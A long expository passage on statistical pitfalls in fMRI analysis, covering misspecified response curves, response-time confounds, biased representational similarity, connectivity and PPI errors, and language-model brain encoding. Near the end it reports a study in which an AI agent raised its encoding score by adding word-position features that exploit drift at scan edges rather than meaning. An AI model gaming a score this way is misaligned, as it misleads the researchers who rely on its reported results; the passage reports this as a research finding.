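Experimenters often vary the time between events to separate their responses. Suppose a second trial has the cue at time 0 again but the picture at time 3. The cue still causes the whole signal, so the recording is the same as before, but the prediction for B now comes two steps later and no longer matches the recording. Fitting both trials together gives A a weight of about 0.53 and B a weight of about 0.41, and leaves about 4.9 of the 12 units of squared signal unexplained. The poor fit reveals the error, but the picture still gets a large weight even though it caused none of the signal.

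To correct the error fully, the analyst also has to stop assuming the response curve. A finite impulse response model can instead estimate the height of the response at every delay from the two trials. A occurs at the same time in both trials and the recordings are identical, so moving B by two steps did not change the signal. A response to B of limited length can fit both recordings only if it is zero at every delay. The model therefore credits the whole signal to A and recovers A's true curve. The first trial alone would not be enough, because any response to B could equally be a response to A that starts one step later.

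### False differences and missed responses

A wrong response curve does not always produce false positives. Loh and colleagues point out that if a model has one regressor of interest, and only that regressor is wrong, the usual test for an effect keeps its stated error rate. This is because an event with no effect produces no response for the model to misplace. But the test may not keep that rate if the error is in another regressor, or if the analyst compares two regressors and only one is wrong.

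An error in the modeled response to one condition can create a false difference between two others. Suppose the example had a third event, a different kind of picture that always appears without a cue, and neither kind of picture affected the voxel. The pictures that follow a cue would still get a weight of 1, because the model credits them with the delayed response to the cue, while the other pictures would get 0. The analyst would report that the voxel responds more to one kind of picture, although the only mistake was in the modeled response to the cue.

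Loh and colleagues give examples of how such mistakes can arise. In studies of task switching, analysts usually assume that the mental switch begins when the trial does, but electrical recordings indicate that it may begin up to 400 milliseconds later, depending on the task. In one memory experiment, the response in the medial temporal lobe peaked about 12 seconds after the start of a 3-second stimulus, much later than standard models predict. The neural activity may have continued after the stimulus ended.

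Wrong models can also hide real effects. In a numerical study of missing, delayed and overly short activity, Loh and colleagues found that misspecification reduced the power to detect a true effect by 20 to 80 percent, at a significance level of 0.013. They also warn that a map with a nominal false positive rate of 0.001 might have an actual rate of 0.004. They give that figure as an illustration, since the real inflation depends on the experiment and the brain region.

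The size, delay and duration of a response are difficult to estimate separately. In *Modeling the hemodynamic response function in fMRI*, Lindquist, Loh and colleagues (2009) tested how well seven response models recovered the height, peak time and width of the response in simulated data from 15 people. The simulated activity started at one of five times, a second apart, and lasted between 1 and 9 seconds, but every model assumed a brief event at the earliest of those times.

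The canonical curve gave reasonable estimates for delays and durations of up to about 3 seconds, but beyond that it greatly underestimated the height. A late response could therefore look like a weak one, and two conditions that differed only in timing could seem to differ in strength. Adding the curve's rate of change to the model helped only slightly, because h(t) + Δh′(t) is close to the shifted curve h(t + Δ) only when the shift Δ is small.

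Two more flexible models did much better. One was a finite impulse response model that favors smooth curves, and the other built the response from three S-shaped curves. But flexibility alone was not enough, since a version of the canonical curve with six adjustable parameters, fitted by a standard optimization routine, gave false positives in about 30 percent of the tests on voxels that contained only noise.

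Lindquist and colleagues also applied the models to scans of 20 people who received heat on the left forearm. In the anterior cingulate cortex, the canonical curve with its rate of change put the peak of the response at about 7 seconds, while the two flexible models put it at 9 to 10 seconds. Only the model with S-shaped curves found significant activity in the secondary somatosensory cortex on the side opposite the heated arm, a region that earlier studies had linked to the intensity of pain.

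### Checking what the model leaves unexplained

If the assumed response is wrong, the residuals (the differences between the recorded and predicted signal) may be large for several time points in a row. Random noise should produce fewer such runs. Loh and colleagues developed a test that averages the residuals within a short moving window, finds the largest average, and compares it with the largest averages from 999 simulated recordings of pure noise.

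The test was tried on a scan of one person who watched an 11-second checkerboard alternating with 30 seconds of rest. The scan was analyzed five times, with the assumed start of the activity shifted by up to 2 seconds in either direction. More voxels failed the test as the timing error grew, and few failed when the timing was correct. For the pain experiment, the same kind of test pointed to errors in the secondary somatosensory cortex, where the standard model had missed the response.

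The test is much weaker for small errors. In simulations with 225 time points, a delay of 5 points went undetected more than half the time even at the lowest noise level. The test also cannot detect an error that other regressors absorb. The first trial with the cue and the picture leaves residuals of exactly zero, so it would pass any test of the residuals. The checkerboard scan was an easier case because it had only one type of event, so no regressor for another event could absorb the misplaced response. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for a model in which several events closely follow one another.

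### Why longer activity looks stronger

In experiments on decision-making, analysts are likely to mistake longer neural activity for stronger activity, because people take longer over some decisions than others. *Detection of time-varying signals in event-related fMRI designs* (Grinband, Wager and colleagues, 2008) surveyed 170 fMRI studies published in the first five months of 2007. Among studies that presented separate events and involved a decision, 82 percent recorded response times, but only 9 percent used them to model brain activity. Most represented every decision as an equally brief impulse.

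Grinband and colleagues proposed the variable epoch model, in which activity on each trial lasts from the stimulus to the response. In their simulations, activity lasted 0.84 seconds on average and varied like real response times. For a moderate effect, the variable epoch model detected the activity in 55 percent of simulated scans, compared with 23 percent for the impulse model. This comparison favored the variable epoch model because the simulated activity matched its assumptions exactly. When the simulated activity had a constant duration, the impulse model did better.

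The simulations also showed that about 88 percent of the impulse model's error came from ignoring differences in the height of the response, and 12 percent from assuming the wrong shape. A longer decision mostly makes the response taller, as stronger neural activity would.

Duration and strength affect the signal differently, at least under good conditions. Grinband and colleagues showed one person checkerboards that varied in either contrast or duration. Higher contrast made the signal rise more steeply without changing when it peaked. Longer stimuli made it peak later, by about 0.7 seconds for each additional second. But the difference is hard to see for short events. The predicted response to one second of activity shares 92 percent of its variance with the response to an impulse, and the share falls to 54 percent for three seconds of activity. An analysis that assumes a fixed response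 shape cannot use the difference, so extra duration shows up in its estimates as extra height.

In a second experiment, eight people watched checkerboards whose durations varied like response times. The group analysis detected 8,793 active voxels with the variable epoch model and 6,520 with the impulse model. The variable epoch model's maps were also more consistent from one scan to the next. However, the experimenters knew how long each stimulus lasted, but in a real decision task, response time is only an upper limit on how long the decision took.

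### The response time paradox

Yarkoni, Barch and colleagues (2009) note in *BOLD Correlates of Trial-by-Trial Reaction Time Variability in Gray and White Matter* that few fMRI studies include response time in their analyses, although it is one of the most common measures in experimental psychology. The omission is paradoxical, since psychologists often choose conditions because people respond to them at different speeds.

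In the Stroop task, for example, which psychologists use to study conflict between competing responses, people name the color in which a word appears. They are slower when the word "red" appears in green than when the word and color match. Suppose responses take 0.7 seconds on matching trials and 0.8 seconds on mismatching ones, and a brain region is active at the same strength from stimulus to response on every trial. The BOLD response is roughly proportional to duration for such short periods, so it will be about 14 percent larger on mismatching trials. An analyst who models every trial as an identical impulse would conclude that the region responds to conflict, but any region that stays active until the person responds would show the same difference, whatever its function. A similar error can occur with concept probes when the concept correlates with another property of the text.

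Activity related to response time is widespread. Yarkoni and colleagues examined five fMRI datasets with different tasks and found that activation came later on slow trials across large parts of the brain, including white matter, which consists mostly of connecting fibers. Slow trials may therefore differ from fast ones in the timing of their BOLD response as well as its size, and a model with one fixed curve will misestimate both. The slide presentation *Improving the validity of brain-behavior associations* shows later work by Jeanette Mumford and colleagues, in which activity related to response time overlaps across seven tasks. Such a general pattern is hard to explain by the particular kind of conflict or effort each task was meant to produce.

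### False associations between people

The same confusion can affect studies of how people differ. In the Stroop example, the estimated conflict effect for one person is approximately

d = g × (RT₂ − RT₁),

where RT₁ and RT₂ are the average response times on matching and mismatching trials, and g is the size of that person's BOLD response per second of activity. The region does not respond to conflict at all, but d still varies between people.

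Some of this variation comes from the difference in response times. If anxious people slow down more on mismatching trials, they will have a larger d, and the study may report that anxiety increases the brain's response to conflict. A researcher could reduce this problem by including each person's slowdown in the group comparison.

A false association can also arise with a trait unrelated to response times. The size of the BOLD response depends on blood vessels, which change with age. Suppose g is 1 for a young adult and 0.7 for an older one, and both respond 0.1 seconds more slowly on mismatching trials. Their estimated conflict effects are then 0.10 and 0.07. The older adult seems to have a weaker response to conflict, although age affected neither the slowdown nor the way the region handles conflict. Including the slowdown in the group comparison cannot fix this, because the slowdown is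 the same for both people.

Including response time in the group model may even make the false association look stronger. If people's slowdowns vary for reasons unrelated to age, accounting for them removes scatter from d and makes the effect of age on g easier to detect. In an example from the slides, the t statistic for age, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from the noise, rose from 2.7 to 7.2 when the group model included response time. A real effect of age on neural activity could produce the same rise, so a researcher cannot tell from the higher value which explanation is right.

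### Modeling response time within each scan

The model that Mumford and colleagues propose deals with response time earlier, in the analysis of each person's scan. It gives each condition a regressor with a constant duration, and adds one regressor for all trials whose duration on each trial equals the response time:

y = β₀ + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + β₃D + ε.

C₁ and C₂ are the predicted signals for the two conditions, and D is the predicted signal for activity that lasts until the response. The difference β₂ − β₁ measures how the conditions differ beyond what response time explains.

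The table compares the weights for matching and mismatching trials in three analyses of the Stroop example, assuming no noise, a response proportional to total activity, and response times that vary only slightly within each condition.

| True activity | Constant duration only | Separate response-time regressor for each condition | Mumford and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same strength until the response | 0.70 and 0.80 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0, with β₃ = 1 |
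| Same brief burst on every trial | 1 and 1 | 1.43 and 1.25 | 1 and 1, with β₃ = 0 |

Conflict does not change the strength of the activity in either case. The first analysis finds a false conflict effect if activity lasts until the response. The second finds a false effect in the other direction if the activity is always brief, because it predicts more signal on slow trials than they produce. The combined model gives the right answer in both cases.

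It can also detect a real difference in strength. Suppose the region produces 1 unit of activity per second on matching trials and 1.5 on mismatching trials. If both conditions have the same number of trials and equally variable response times, β₃ is 1.25, the average of the two rates. The condition weights are about −0.18 and 0.20, and their difference correctly indicates stronger activity on mismatching trials. Each weight is an extrapolation to a response time of zero, so only the comparison between conditions is useful, and the negative weight does not mean that matching trials suppressed the region.

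Removing activity related to response time can also remove part of the effect researchers want to study. If a region resolves conflict by working for longer, the longer activity is evidence of how it does so. The statistical model can show that the evidence for conflict consists of longer activity, but not whether that activity resolves the conflict or merely continues until the person responds. Researchers need another reason to conclude that it resolves the conflict.

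An experiment can separate time from difficulty more directly by controlling both. In *Decomposing Effects of Time on Task Reveals an Anteroposterior Gradient* (2013), five people each judged the direction of moving dots in at least 2,592 trials. The experimenters randomly varied how long the dots appeared, from about 0.2 to 3.3 seconds, and how many moved in the same direction. People had to wait until the dots disappeared and then answer within 350 milliseconds, so hard trials were no longer than easy ones on average. People may have reached some decisions before the dots disappeared, so they may have spent less time deciding than the display time suggests.

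*Brain responses vary in duration* (2025) reports that adjusting for response time is still uncommon. The paper recommends using flexible curves to relate duration to the signal, because the relationship may not be linear. It extends the argument to other varying durations, such as how long a stimulus stays on the screen or how long a person looks at one place.

### Why removing a regressor can make things worse

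Adding response times and other events to a model often creates collinearity, where some regressors are nearly linear combinations of others. The data then contain little information about how to divide credit among them. If the model is otherwise correct, the estimates are still right on average, but they vary more from one scan to the next.

How much this matters depends on the question. In the first trial with the cue and the picture, the predicted signals for A and B overlap heavily. With independent noise, the overlap triples the variance of the estimated difference between A and B but lowers the variance of their estimated sum by 40 percent. We can therefore estimate their combined contribution fairly well, but can't reliably tell which one contributed more.

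In *Unintended bias in the pursuit of collinearity solutions in fMRI analysis*, Mumford, Demidenko and colleagues (2025) introduced a contrast-based variance inflation factor, which measures how much collinearity increases the variance of the estimate for the comparison a researcher wants to make. They used data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, which follows a large group of US children as they grow up. The children did a task in which a cue shows how much money is at stake, and after a delay they must respond quickly to a target. Anticipation, response and feedback follow one another closely, so their predicted BOLD signals overlap.

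Researchers who notice collinearity after collecting their data often simplify the model. Mumford and colleagues found that three common simplifications can bias the results: leaving out parts of the task, representing extended activity as brief impulses, and ignoring differences in response time. As an example of the first, suppose the analyst now has the correct response curve, and the cue again causes the whole signal. A model with both events correctly gives the cue a weight of 1 and the picture a weight of 0. If the analyst drops the cue to avoid collinearity, the picture gets a weight of 0.67. This estimate varies less, but it is wrong on average, and more data will not correct it.

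Another common remedy is to orthogonalize the regressors, which means removing from one regressor everything it shares with another. Mumford, Poline and Poldrack (2015), in *Orthogonalization of Regressors in fMRI Models*, warn that researchers often misunderstand what this does, and that some software does it automatically. Suppose the picture causes the whole signal. The original model correctly gives the cue a weight of 0 and the picture a weight of 1. If the analyst removes from the picture's regressor the part it shares with the cue's, the cue's weight rises to 0.67, while the picture's stays at 1. The cue now gets all the credit for the shared part, even though the fit is exactly as good as before and nothing in the data supports that choice.

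For the money task, Mumford and colleagues recommend a "saturated" model that includes every part of the task as well as response times. They designed it to reduce these biases, and its collinearity was comparable to that of the simpler models, so using it need not greatly reduce precision, at least for this task. But the assumed response curve can be wrong even when the model includes every event. If the response to the cue comes later than the model assumes, the model can still attribute some of that response to the target.

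## How deconvolution can create apparent similarity and connectivity

A general linear model estimates a weight for each type of event in each voxel. Many studies then analyze these weights to test whether two events produce similar patterns across voxels or whether two regions work together. The errors in the weights for different events are often correlated, even when they look like harmless noise in a single voxel, and researchers can mistake that correlation for a property of the brain.

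### Comparing patterns of activity

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers estimate a weight for each voxel in a region under each experimental condition. They treat the weights for each condition as an activity pattern, correlate every pair of patterns, and arrange the correlations in a similarity matrix. If pictures of dogs and cats produce similar patterns and pictures of hammers produce a different one, the researchers may infer that the region groups animals together.

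*Representational structure or task structure?* (Cai, Schuck and colleagues, 2019) applied RSA to scans of 24 people doing a decision task with 16 conditions. People saw an overlaid face and house and made judgments about one of them. Each condition could lead to only two others, so some conditions often followed one another closely. The conditions fell into three categories according to these transitions. The similarity matrix for the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, clearly showed the same three categories, so the region seemed to represent the structure of the task.

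Other regions gave similar results, however, and so did white noise. When the researchers substituted it for the recordings and repeated the analysis, the resulting matrix explained on average 84 percent of the variance in the similarities between different conditions in the real data.

### How least squares turns noise into similarity

Substituting the model y = Xβ + ε into the least-squares formula gives

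β̂ = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε.

The second term is the error in the estimated weights. The noise ε differs from voxel to voxel, but the matrix that multiplies it is the same for every voxel and depends only on the predicted signals. Let U be the covariance of the true weights across voxels, which is what RSA tries to measure, and Σ the covariance of the noise over time. The covariance of the estimated weights is then

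U + (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀΣX(XᵀX)⁻¹.

If the noise is independent across time points, with variance σ², the second term simplifies to σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, which still creates correlations between conditions whenever their predicted signals overlap.

For example, suppose events A, B and C always occur in that order at times 0, 1 and 2, and the response is the toy curve 0, 1, 2, 1. Then

| XᵀX | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
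| A | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 6 |

and its inverse is

| (XᵀX)⁻¹ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

In a region that doesn't respond to any of the events, the estimated patterns for A and B will correlate at about −0.76, and those for A and C at about 0.50. Because the predicted signals overlap, noise that raises the estimated weight of A tends to lower that of B, which tends to raise that of C. An analyst might conclude that the region represents A and C similarly and B in the opposite way.

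Adding voxels or participants only makes the estimates of these false correlations more precise. Repeating the events reduces the correlations if the region responds to those events. Suppose the true patterns are unrelated and their weights have a variance of 1. The expected correlation between A and C is 0.14 if the noise variance is 1, and 0.40 if it is 10. With ten well-separated repetitions of the sequence, it falls from 0.40 to 0.14.

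In an earlier paper, *A Bayesian method for reducing bias in neural representational similarity analysis* (2016), Cai and colleagues suggested why researchers had overlooked the problem. RSA began in vision research, where experimenters can show each picture many times in random order. The bias then falls mostly on the diagonal of the matrix, which researchers usually ignore. Studies of memory and decision-making tend to have weaker signals and often have to present their conditions in a particular order.

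The bias can also create false links with behavior. If the analyst uses response times to set the duration of each event, as many decision studies should, the predicted signals overlap differently for fast and slow responders. Their similarity matrices may then differ even if their brains represent the task identically.

### Why raw images don't solve the problem

Some researchers try to avoid the bias by skipping the regression and using the image recorded about six seconds after each event, near the peak of the response, as that event's pattern. Cai and colleagues tested this approach on scans of people at rest, labeling the recordings as if the people had been doing the 16-condition task. The analysis again found structure, and on average the predicted bias explained 51 percent of its variance.

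Slow fluctuations in the fMRI signal make images taken close together look alike, and this was enough to produce the structure in the resting scans. In a real task, the response to one event also extends into the images for neighboring events. In the toy example, the image at the peak of A's response contains A's and B's patterns in a two-to-one ratio. The table compares this error with the one from regression.

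| Pair of events | True correlation | Regression on pure noise | Images at the peak, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | −0.76 | 0.73 |
| B and C | 0 | −0.76 | 0.73 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The same order of events makes neighboring events look like opposites in one analysis and nearly alike in the other. Finding a similar grouping with both methods would therefore be better evidence than finding it with only one, although slow noise affects both.

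### Estimating one response per trial

Some questions require a separate estimate for every trial, such as whether pictures that people later remembered produced different patterns from those they forgot. Each trial then gets its own regressor, so the noise can't be averaged out over repetitions. If A, B and C are single trials, their overlap multiplies the variance of the estimates by 2.4 for A and C and by 4.2 for B, compared with an isolated trial.

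Analysts can reduce this variance by adding a penalty on large weights. But a penalized regression no longer fully separates overlapping responses, so each trial's estimate includes some of its neighbors' activity. Cai and colleagues also argue that with such a penalty, slow noise makes the estimates for adjacent trials more similar. Slow noise could therefore explain why patterns recorded close together in time look more alike, even if the brain's responses don't change. Other researchers had proposed that the patterns themselves drift.

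### Comparing separate scanning runs

A scanning session usually consists of several runs with breaks between them. Researchers can correlate the pattern for A in one run with the pattern for B in another. Noise in different runs is approximately independent, so the product of the two errors averages to zero, which removes the bias term from the covariance.

The correlations are still too small, because noise inflates the variance of each pattern. Even a condition's correlation with itself falls below 1, and in noisy data it can be negative or lower than that condition's correlation with another. This makes the correlation matrix hard to interpret as a measure of similarity.

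Using separate runs also doesn't correct a wrong response curve. Suppose A and B occur one time step apart, their true patterns a and b are unrelated, and every response comes one step later than the analyst assumes. Even without noise, least squares then estimates the pattern for A as −0.5b and the pattern for B as a + b. The two estimates have a correlation of −0.71, which is the same between runs as within them because the analyst makes the same error in every run.

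### Estimating the similarity directly

Cai and colleagues developed Bayesian RSA, which avoids calculating the patterns first. It assumes that each voxel's weights are random draws from a distribution with covariance U. Leaving aside differences between voxels, the recorded signal should then have the covariance

XUXᵀ + Σ.

The method searches for the U that makes the recordings most probable, taking into account all the patterns that could have produced them. Because the formula includes the noise, the method is less likely to attribute correlated errors to the brain. The 2019 version also estimates fluctuations that many voxels share.

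To test Bayesian RSA, Cai and colleagues added simulated responses with a known similarity structure to about 4 percent of the voxels in a region, using resting scans as the noise. At the weakest signal level, the similarity matrix from ordinary RSA had a correlation of −0.06 with the true structure, the same as expected from pure noise. Bayesian RSA did best when the signal was weak, as it usually is outside the sensory areas. When the signal was strong, comparing separate runs worked better if the analysis also corrected for noise shared between voxels.

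Bayesian RSA did not remove the bias completely. As more simulated participants were added, its average result stopped improving before it matched the true structure, and at the weakest signal level it looked increasingly like the structure expected from noise. The researchers therefore recommend checking whether the fitted model predicts a new run better than a model without any task responses. In their simulations, this check rejected every result from data without a signal, but it also rejected some results in which the true structure was visible. Bayesian RSA also relies on the assumed HRF. The researchers recommend improving the experiment first, by varying the order of conditions between runs and people and by taking more measurements.

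Earlier RSA studies with strong signals and well-randomized conditions should have little of this bias. The risk is greatest when the hypothesis is about the order of events in the task, because the bias may then look like the expected result.

### False correlations between regions

Functional connectivity is the correlation between the signals of two regions, often measured while people rest. Most such studies don't deconvolve the signals, so a difference between the regions' blood vessels can change the measured correlation. If two regions are active at the same time but the blood response in one is two seconds slower, their signals will be less correlated than their neural activity. If one region instead becomes active two seconds before the other and its blood response is two seconds slower, the signals will line up even though the neural activity did not.

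Rangaprakash, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Hemodynamic response function (HRF) variability confounds resting-state fMRI functional connectivity*, simulated pairs of regions with known neural correlations and different response curves. Differences of up to 4 seconds in the time to peak changed the correlation by up to 50 percent, while differences in width changed it by up to 5 percent. They also report a change of up to 50 percent from differences in height. This is surprising because multiplying a signal by a constant does not affect its correlations, so some other property of the simulated signals must have changed along with the height. Weak connections changed most in percentage terms, partly because a small absolute change is a large percentage of a small correlation.

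The researchers then scanned 47 healthy adults at rest and compared the correlations among 58 brain regions with and without deconvolution. The correlations differed by 30.5 percent on average, with a median of 11.5 percent. In absolute terms, the average difference was only about 0.04. Nobody knows the true correlations in these scans, and the deconvolution method had to estimate both the neural activity and the response curve from the same signal. The percentages therefore measure how much the two sets of correlations differ, and either set could be wrong.

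A check by Rangaprakash and colleagues suggests that the response curves explain only part of this disagreement. After deconvolution, 16.2 percent of all connections changed by at least 25 percent. Among the quarter of connections whose regions had the most similar estimated curves, 14.6 percent changed that much. If differences between curves were the main cause, this second share should have been much lower, so deconvolution may have changed many of the correlations for other reasons. Rangaprakash and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that even small differences between curves matter.

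### False changes in connectivity during a task

Researchers also use psychophysiological interaction (PPI) analysis to test whether a task changes the connection between regions. They choose a "seed" region and test whether its signal predicts the signals of other regions better in one condition than in another. The regression includes the task, the seed's signal, and an interaction regressor, which is the product of the two.

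The interaction happens between nerve cells, before the blood response. Gitelman, Penny and colleagues (2003), in *Modeling regional and psychophysiologic interactions in fMRI*, therefore argued for deconvolution. The analyst estimates the seed's neural activity x̂, multiplies it by the task variable p, and convolves the product with the assumed response curve h. Suppose p is 1 during the task and 0 otherwise, and the task takes up half the scan. Writing ∗ for convolution, the interaction regressor is

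h ∗ (p x̂) = ½(h ∗ x̂) + h ∗ [(p − ½) x̂].

The first part is a half-strength copy of the seed's signal and has nothing to do with the task. If deconvolving and reconvolving returned exactly the original signal, the seed's own regressor would absorb this part. In practice the reconvolved signal differs from the original, so a region with a constant connection to the seed can get a nonzero interaction weight, as if the task had changed the connection.

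In *Imperfect (De)convolution may introduce spurious psychophysiological interactions and how to avoid it*, Di, Reynolds and Biswal (2017) demonstrated the error in two datasets. The false effects usually appeared between regions already known to be connected, so they could easily have seemed plausible. The researchers found two remedies. One is to center the task variable by subtracting its average before multiplying, which removes the first part of the formula. The other is to add the deconvolved and reconvolved seed signal as a separate regressor.

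He, Tahayori and colleagues (2025), in *Common pitfalls during model specification in psychophysiological interaction analysis*, showed how large the effect can be. They scanned 201 people, 94 with seizure disorders, as the participants judged whether made-up words rhymed or whether patterns of slashes matched. The seed was in the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. Without centering, the seed's connections seemed to strengthen across much of the brain during rhyming. The analysis also found a change in the seed's connection with itself, a clear sign that the model was wrong. With centering, only the seed's connections with language regions were stronger during rhyming.

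The software caused a second error by removing autocorrelation from the seed's signal before deconvolution, which changed the signal's shape. Undoing that step eliminated the false effect at the seed even without centering, but left widespread false effects elsewhere. A model can therefore be wrong even if it shows no false effect at the seed. Comparing people with and without seizures also hid most of the error, because the error affected both groups.

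He and colleagues then reviewed 164 PPI studies published from 2018 to 2022, after Di, Reynolds and Biswal's warning. They judged that the lack of centering had probably affected 16 and was unlikely to have affected 82. The other 66 did not report enough detail to tell.

Researchers disagree about whether PPI needs deconvolution. *Psychophysiological interactions in a visual checkerboard task* (Di and Biswal, 2017) found generally similar results with and without it, and suggested that it may be unnecessary when conditions alternate in long blocks. In studies cited by He and colleagues, however, deconvolution improved sensitivity. An alternative to PPI is to estimate each region's response on every trial and correlate these estimates. *Understanding psychophysiological interaction and its relations to beta series correlation* (Di, Zhang and Biswal, 2021) reports that this method can detect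 differences in connectivity similar to those found with PPI.

### The dispute over Granger causality

Granger causality tests whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another signal beyond what that signal's own past provides. Researchers use it to infer the direction of influence between brain regions. It seems especially vulnerable to differences in blood vessels between regions, because the BOLD response of the region that acts first may peak last. Deshpande, James and Hu reported simulations in which such differences led to wrong results.

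Other researchers replied that a slower response need not create a false influence. Barnett and Seth (2011), in *Behaviour of Granger causality under filtering*, argued on theoretical grounds that filtering leaves Granger causality unchanged, and Seth, Chorley and Barnett (2013) found in simulations that the inferences hold despite many differences in the blood response, including its time to peak. The theoretical argument requires the response to be minimum-phase, meaning that a stable calculation could recover past neural activity exactly from the past BOLD signal alone. The past BOLD signal then contains the same information as the past neural activity, so if one region's neural activity doesn't help predict another's, its BOLD signal won't help predict the other's BOLD signal either, even if it peaks earlier.

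Novelli and colleagues found that common models of the response are minimum-phase for many plausible parameter values. They say the argument protects the significance test against false positives but does not preserve the estimated strength of an influence. It fails if the response has an initial dip or a delayed onset. A late peak is harmless because the response still starts immediately, but with a delayed onset the latest neural activity has not yet reached the signal. The scanner must also sample quickly relative to the milliseconds that neural signals take to travel between regions.

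Ordinary scans don't meet the sampling condition. *Variational Bayesian causal connectivity analysis for fMRI* describes a method that accounts for differences between response curves when it is given the true curves. The method can still infer an influence in the wrong direction if the samples are too far apart, and noise adds further error.

Wen, Rangarajan and Ding (2013), in *Is Granger Causality a Viable Technique for Analyzing fMRI Data?*, proposed testing only whether the fMRI estimate of one region's influence on another rises when the true influence grows. They simulated two regions that influence each other, with a sample every 2 seconds and moderate noise. The estimate tracked the true influence in the same direction in 50 percent of tests and falsely tracked the influence in the opposite direction in 0.5 percent. When the regions' response times differed, with a standard deviation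 of 0.8 seconds, the rates were 27.5 and 8 percent. Correcting for these differences brought the rates to 37 and 2 percent, but the correction requires measuring each region's delay.

The mathematical reply is convincing when its conditions hold, but it gives little assurance about a scan that samples every two seconds. Even a correct Granger result may reflect blood flow instead of neural activity. Webb, Ferguson and colleagues (2013), in *BOLD Granger Causality Reflects Vascular Anatomy*, found that the apparent direction of influence ran from areas where arteries enter the brain toward large veins, both at rest and during tasks. The reply also doesn't help studies of functional connectivity. Novelli and colleagues point out that differences in the hemodynamic response can create false correlations even if the response is minimum-phase and the scanner samples quickly.

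### Structure from the design and the prior

A penalized regression shows how an ill-posed inversion combines the data with the analyst's choices. If the penalty is λ times the sum of the squared weights, the estimate is

β̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀXβ + (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀε,

where I is the identity matrix. With no penalty, the first term equals the true weights and all the false structure comes from the noise in the second. A larger penalty reduces the noise but mixes the true weights of overlapping events. In the example with A, B and C, a very large penalty gives neighboring events a correlation of 0.87 even if the recording has no noise and their true patterns are unrelated.

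The timing of the events determines which weights the regression mixes, and the penalty determines how much it mixes them. The penalty acts as a prior that favors small weights, so the estimated weights reflect the design and the prior as well as the data. Sparse autoencoders raise the same concern because they also invert their data under a prior. Running the full analysis on pure noise shows what structure the design can create without any signal. Seeing how the penalty affects real signals requires a second test, using simulated signals whose true structure the researcher knows.

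## Predicting brain scans from language models

Researchers who use language models to predict brain scans run a check similar to the pure-noise test. They replace the language model with features that contain almost no information about language, such as each word's position in the story, and compare the predictions. In several widely used datasets, these simple features predicted the scans about as well as the language model or better.

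In these studies, people hear or read a text in the scanner, a language model processes the same text, and a regression learns to predict the scan from the model's activations. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential 2021 study in which Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models this way. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, did best. In one dataset it accounted for all of the explainable variance, meaning the variance left after allowing for noise. Models that predicted the next word better also predicted brain activity better, and Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction shapes how the brain understands language.

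### From activations to a predicted scan

*LITcoder* (Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The researcher runs the text through the language model and saves each token's activation at one layer. A listener hears three or four tokens a second, but the scanner records one volume (an image of the whole brain) every 1.5 to 2 seconds. The researcher therefore combines the activations into one vector per volume, for instance by averaging them. *LITcoder* reports that keeping only the last token's activation gave worse predictions, as we would expect if every word adds to the blood response.

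The next step allows for the delay of that response. If aₜ is the combined activation at volume t, the analyst places several delayed copies side by side:

Aₜ = [aₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₂, aₜ₋₃, aₜ₋₄].

If the scanner records a volume every 2 seconds, these copies cover delays of 2 to 8 seconds. This method applies the finite impulse response model to activations instead of events, so the regression estimates a separate response curve for every feature in every voxel. In two of the three datasets that Binhuraib and colleagues tested, predictions improved until the delays covered about 9 to 12 seconds.

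The analyst then fits a ridge regression for each voxel, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights. An activation in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 numbers, so four copies require 6,400 weights per voxel, which is often more than the number of volumes. Without the penalty, many sets of weights would then fit the training data perfectly.

Finally, the analyst predicts the response to text not used for fitting and correlates the prediction with the recording. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026), for example, used scans of seven people listening to autobiographical stories from the Moth Radio Hour, with nine stories for fitting and a tenth for testing.

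These correlations often average below 0.1 across the whole brain, because the recordings are noisy and many voxels respond little to language. A small confound can therefore have a large effect on the score. For example, features that perfectly track a component accounting for 0.8 percent of a voxel's variance will reach a correlation of 0.09 in that voxel.

### Drift at the edges of a scan

Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, came across such a component while testing a method for building readable models. An AI agent, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote code that turned the words of a story into features. A fixed program used ridge regression to predict the scans from those features and returned only a score, which the agent used to revise its code. The agent was not allowed to train the features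 or use the brain data to build them. Because the features were code, the researchers could read what each one computed.

The data came from one person who listened to 84 stories. The scanner recorded a volume of 95,556 voxels every 2 seconds. The program fitted the regression on 8 stories and scored it on 3 others. The researchers kept 10 more stories hidden from the agent. For comparison, they gave GPT-2 XL each word and the ten words before it, then ran its activations through the same program.

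GPT-2 XL scored 0.079. The agent's features improved slowly to 0.067, and then a single revision raised the score to 0.104 by adding features that encoded only a word's position in the story, not its meaning. Those features alone scored about 0.090, higher than GPT-2 XL.

The researchers then averaged the brain's response at each position in the scan. It started unusually high and ended unusually low, whatever the story was about. They found the same pattern in two other people. In each of the three people, the first five volumes were above the scan's average in at least 83 of 84 scans, and the last five were below it in at least 83. When the researchers fitted the position features to half of the scans, the predicted curve correlated at 0.97 with the average response in the other half.

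Testing on held-out stories does not reveal this problem, because their scans have the same drift. The position features also raised the score on the ten held-out stories. Mehta and colleagues then rescored the same fitted models without the first and last 30 volumes of each held-out scan.

| Model | Hidden stories, whole scan | Hidden stories, edges removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.046 | 0.047 |
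| Agent's model before the jump | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| Agent's model after the jump | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| Agent's final model | 0.048 | 0.026 |

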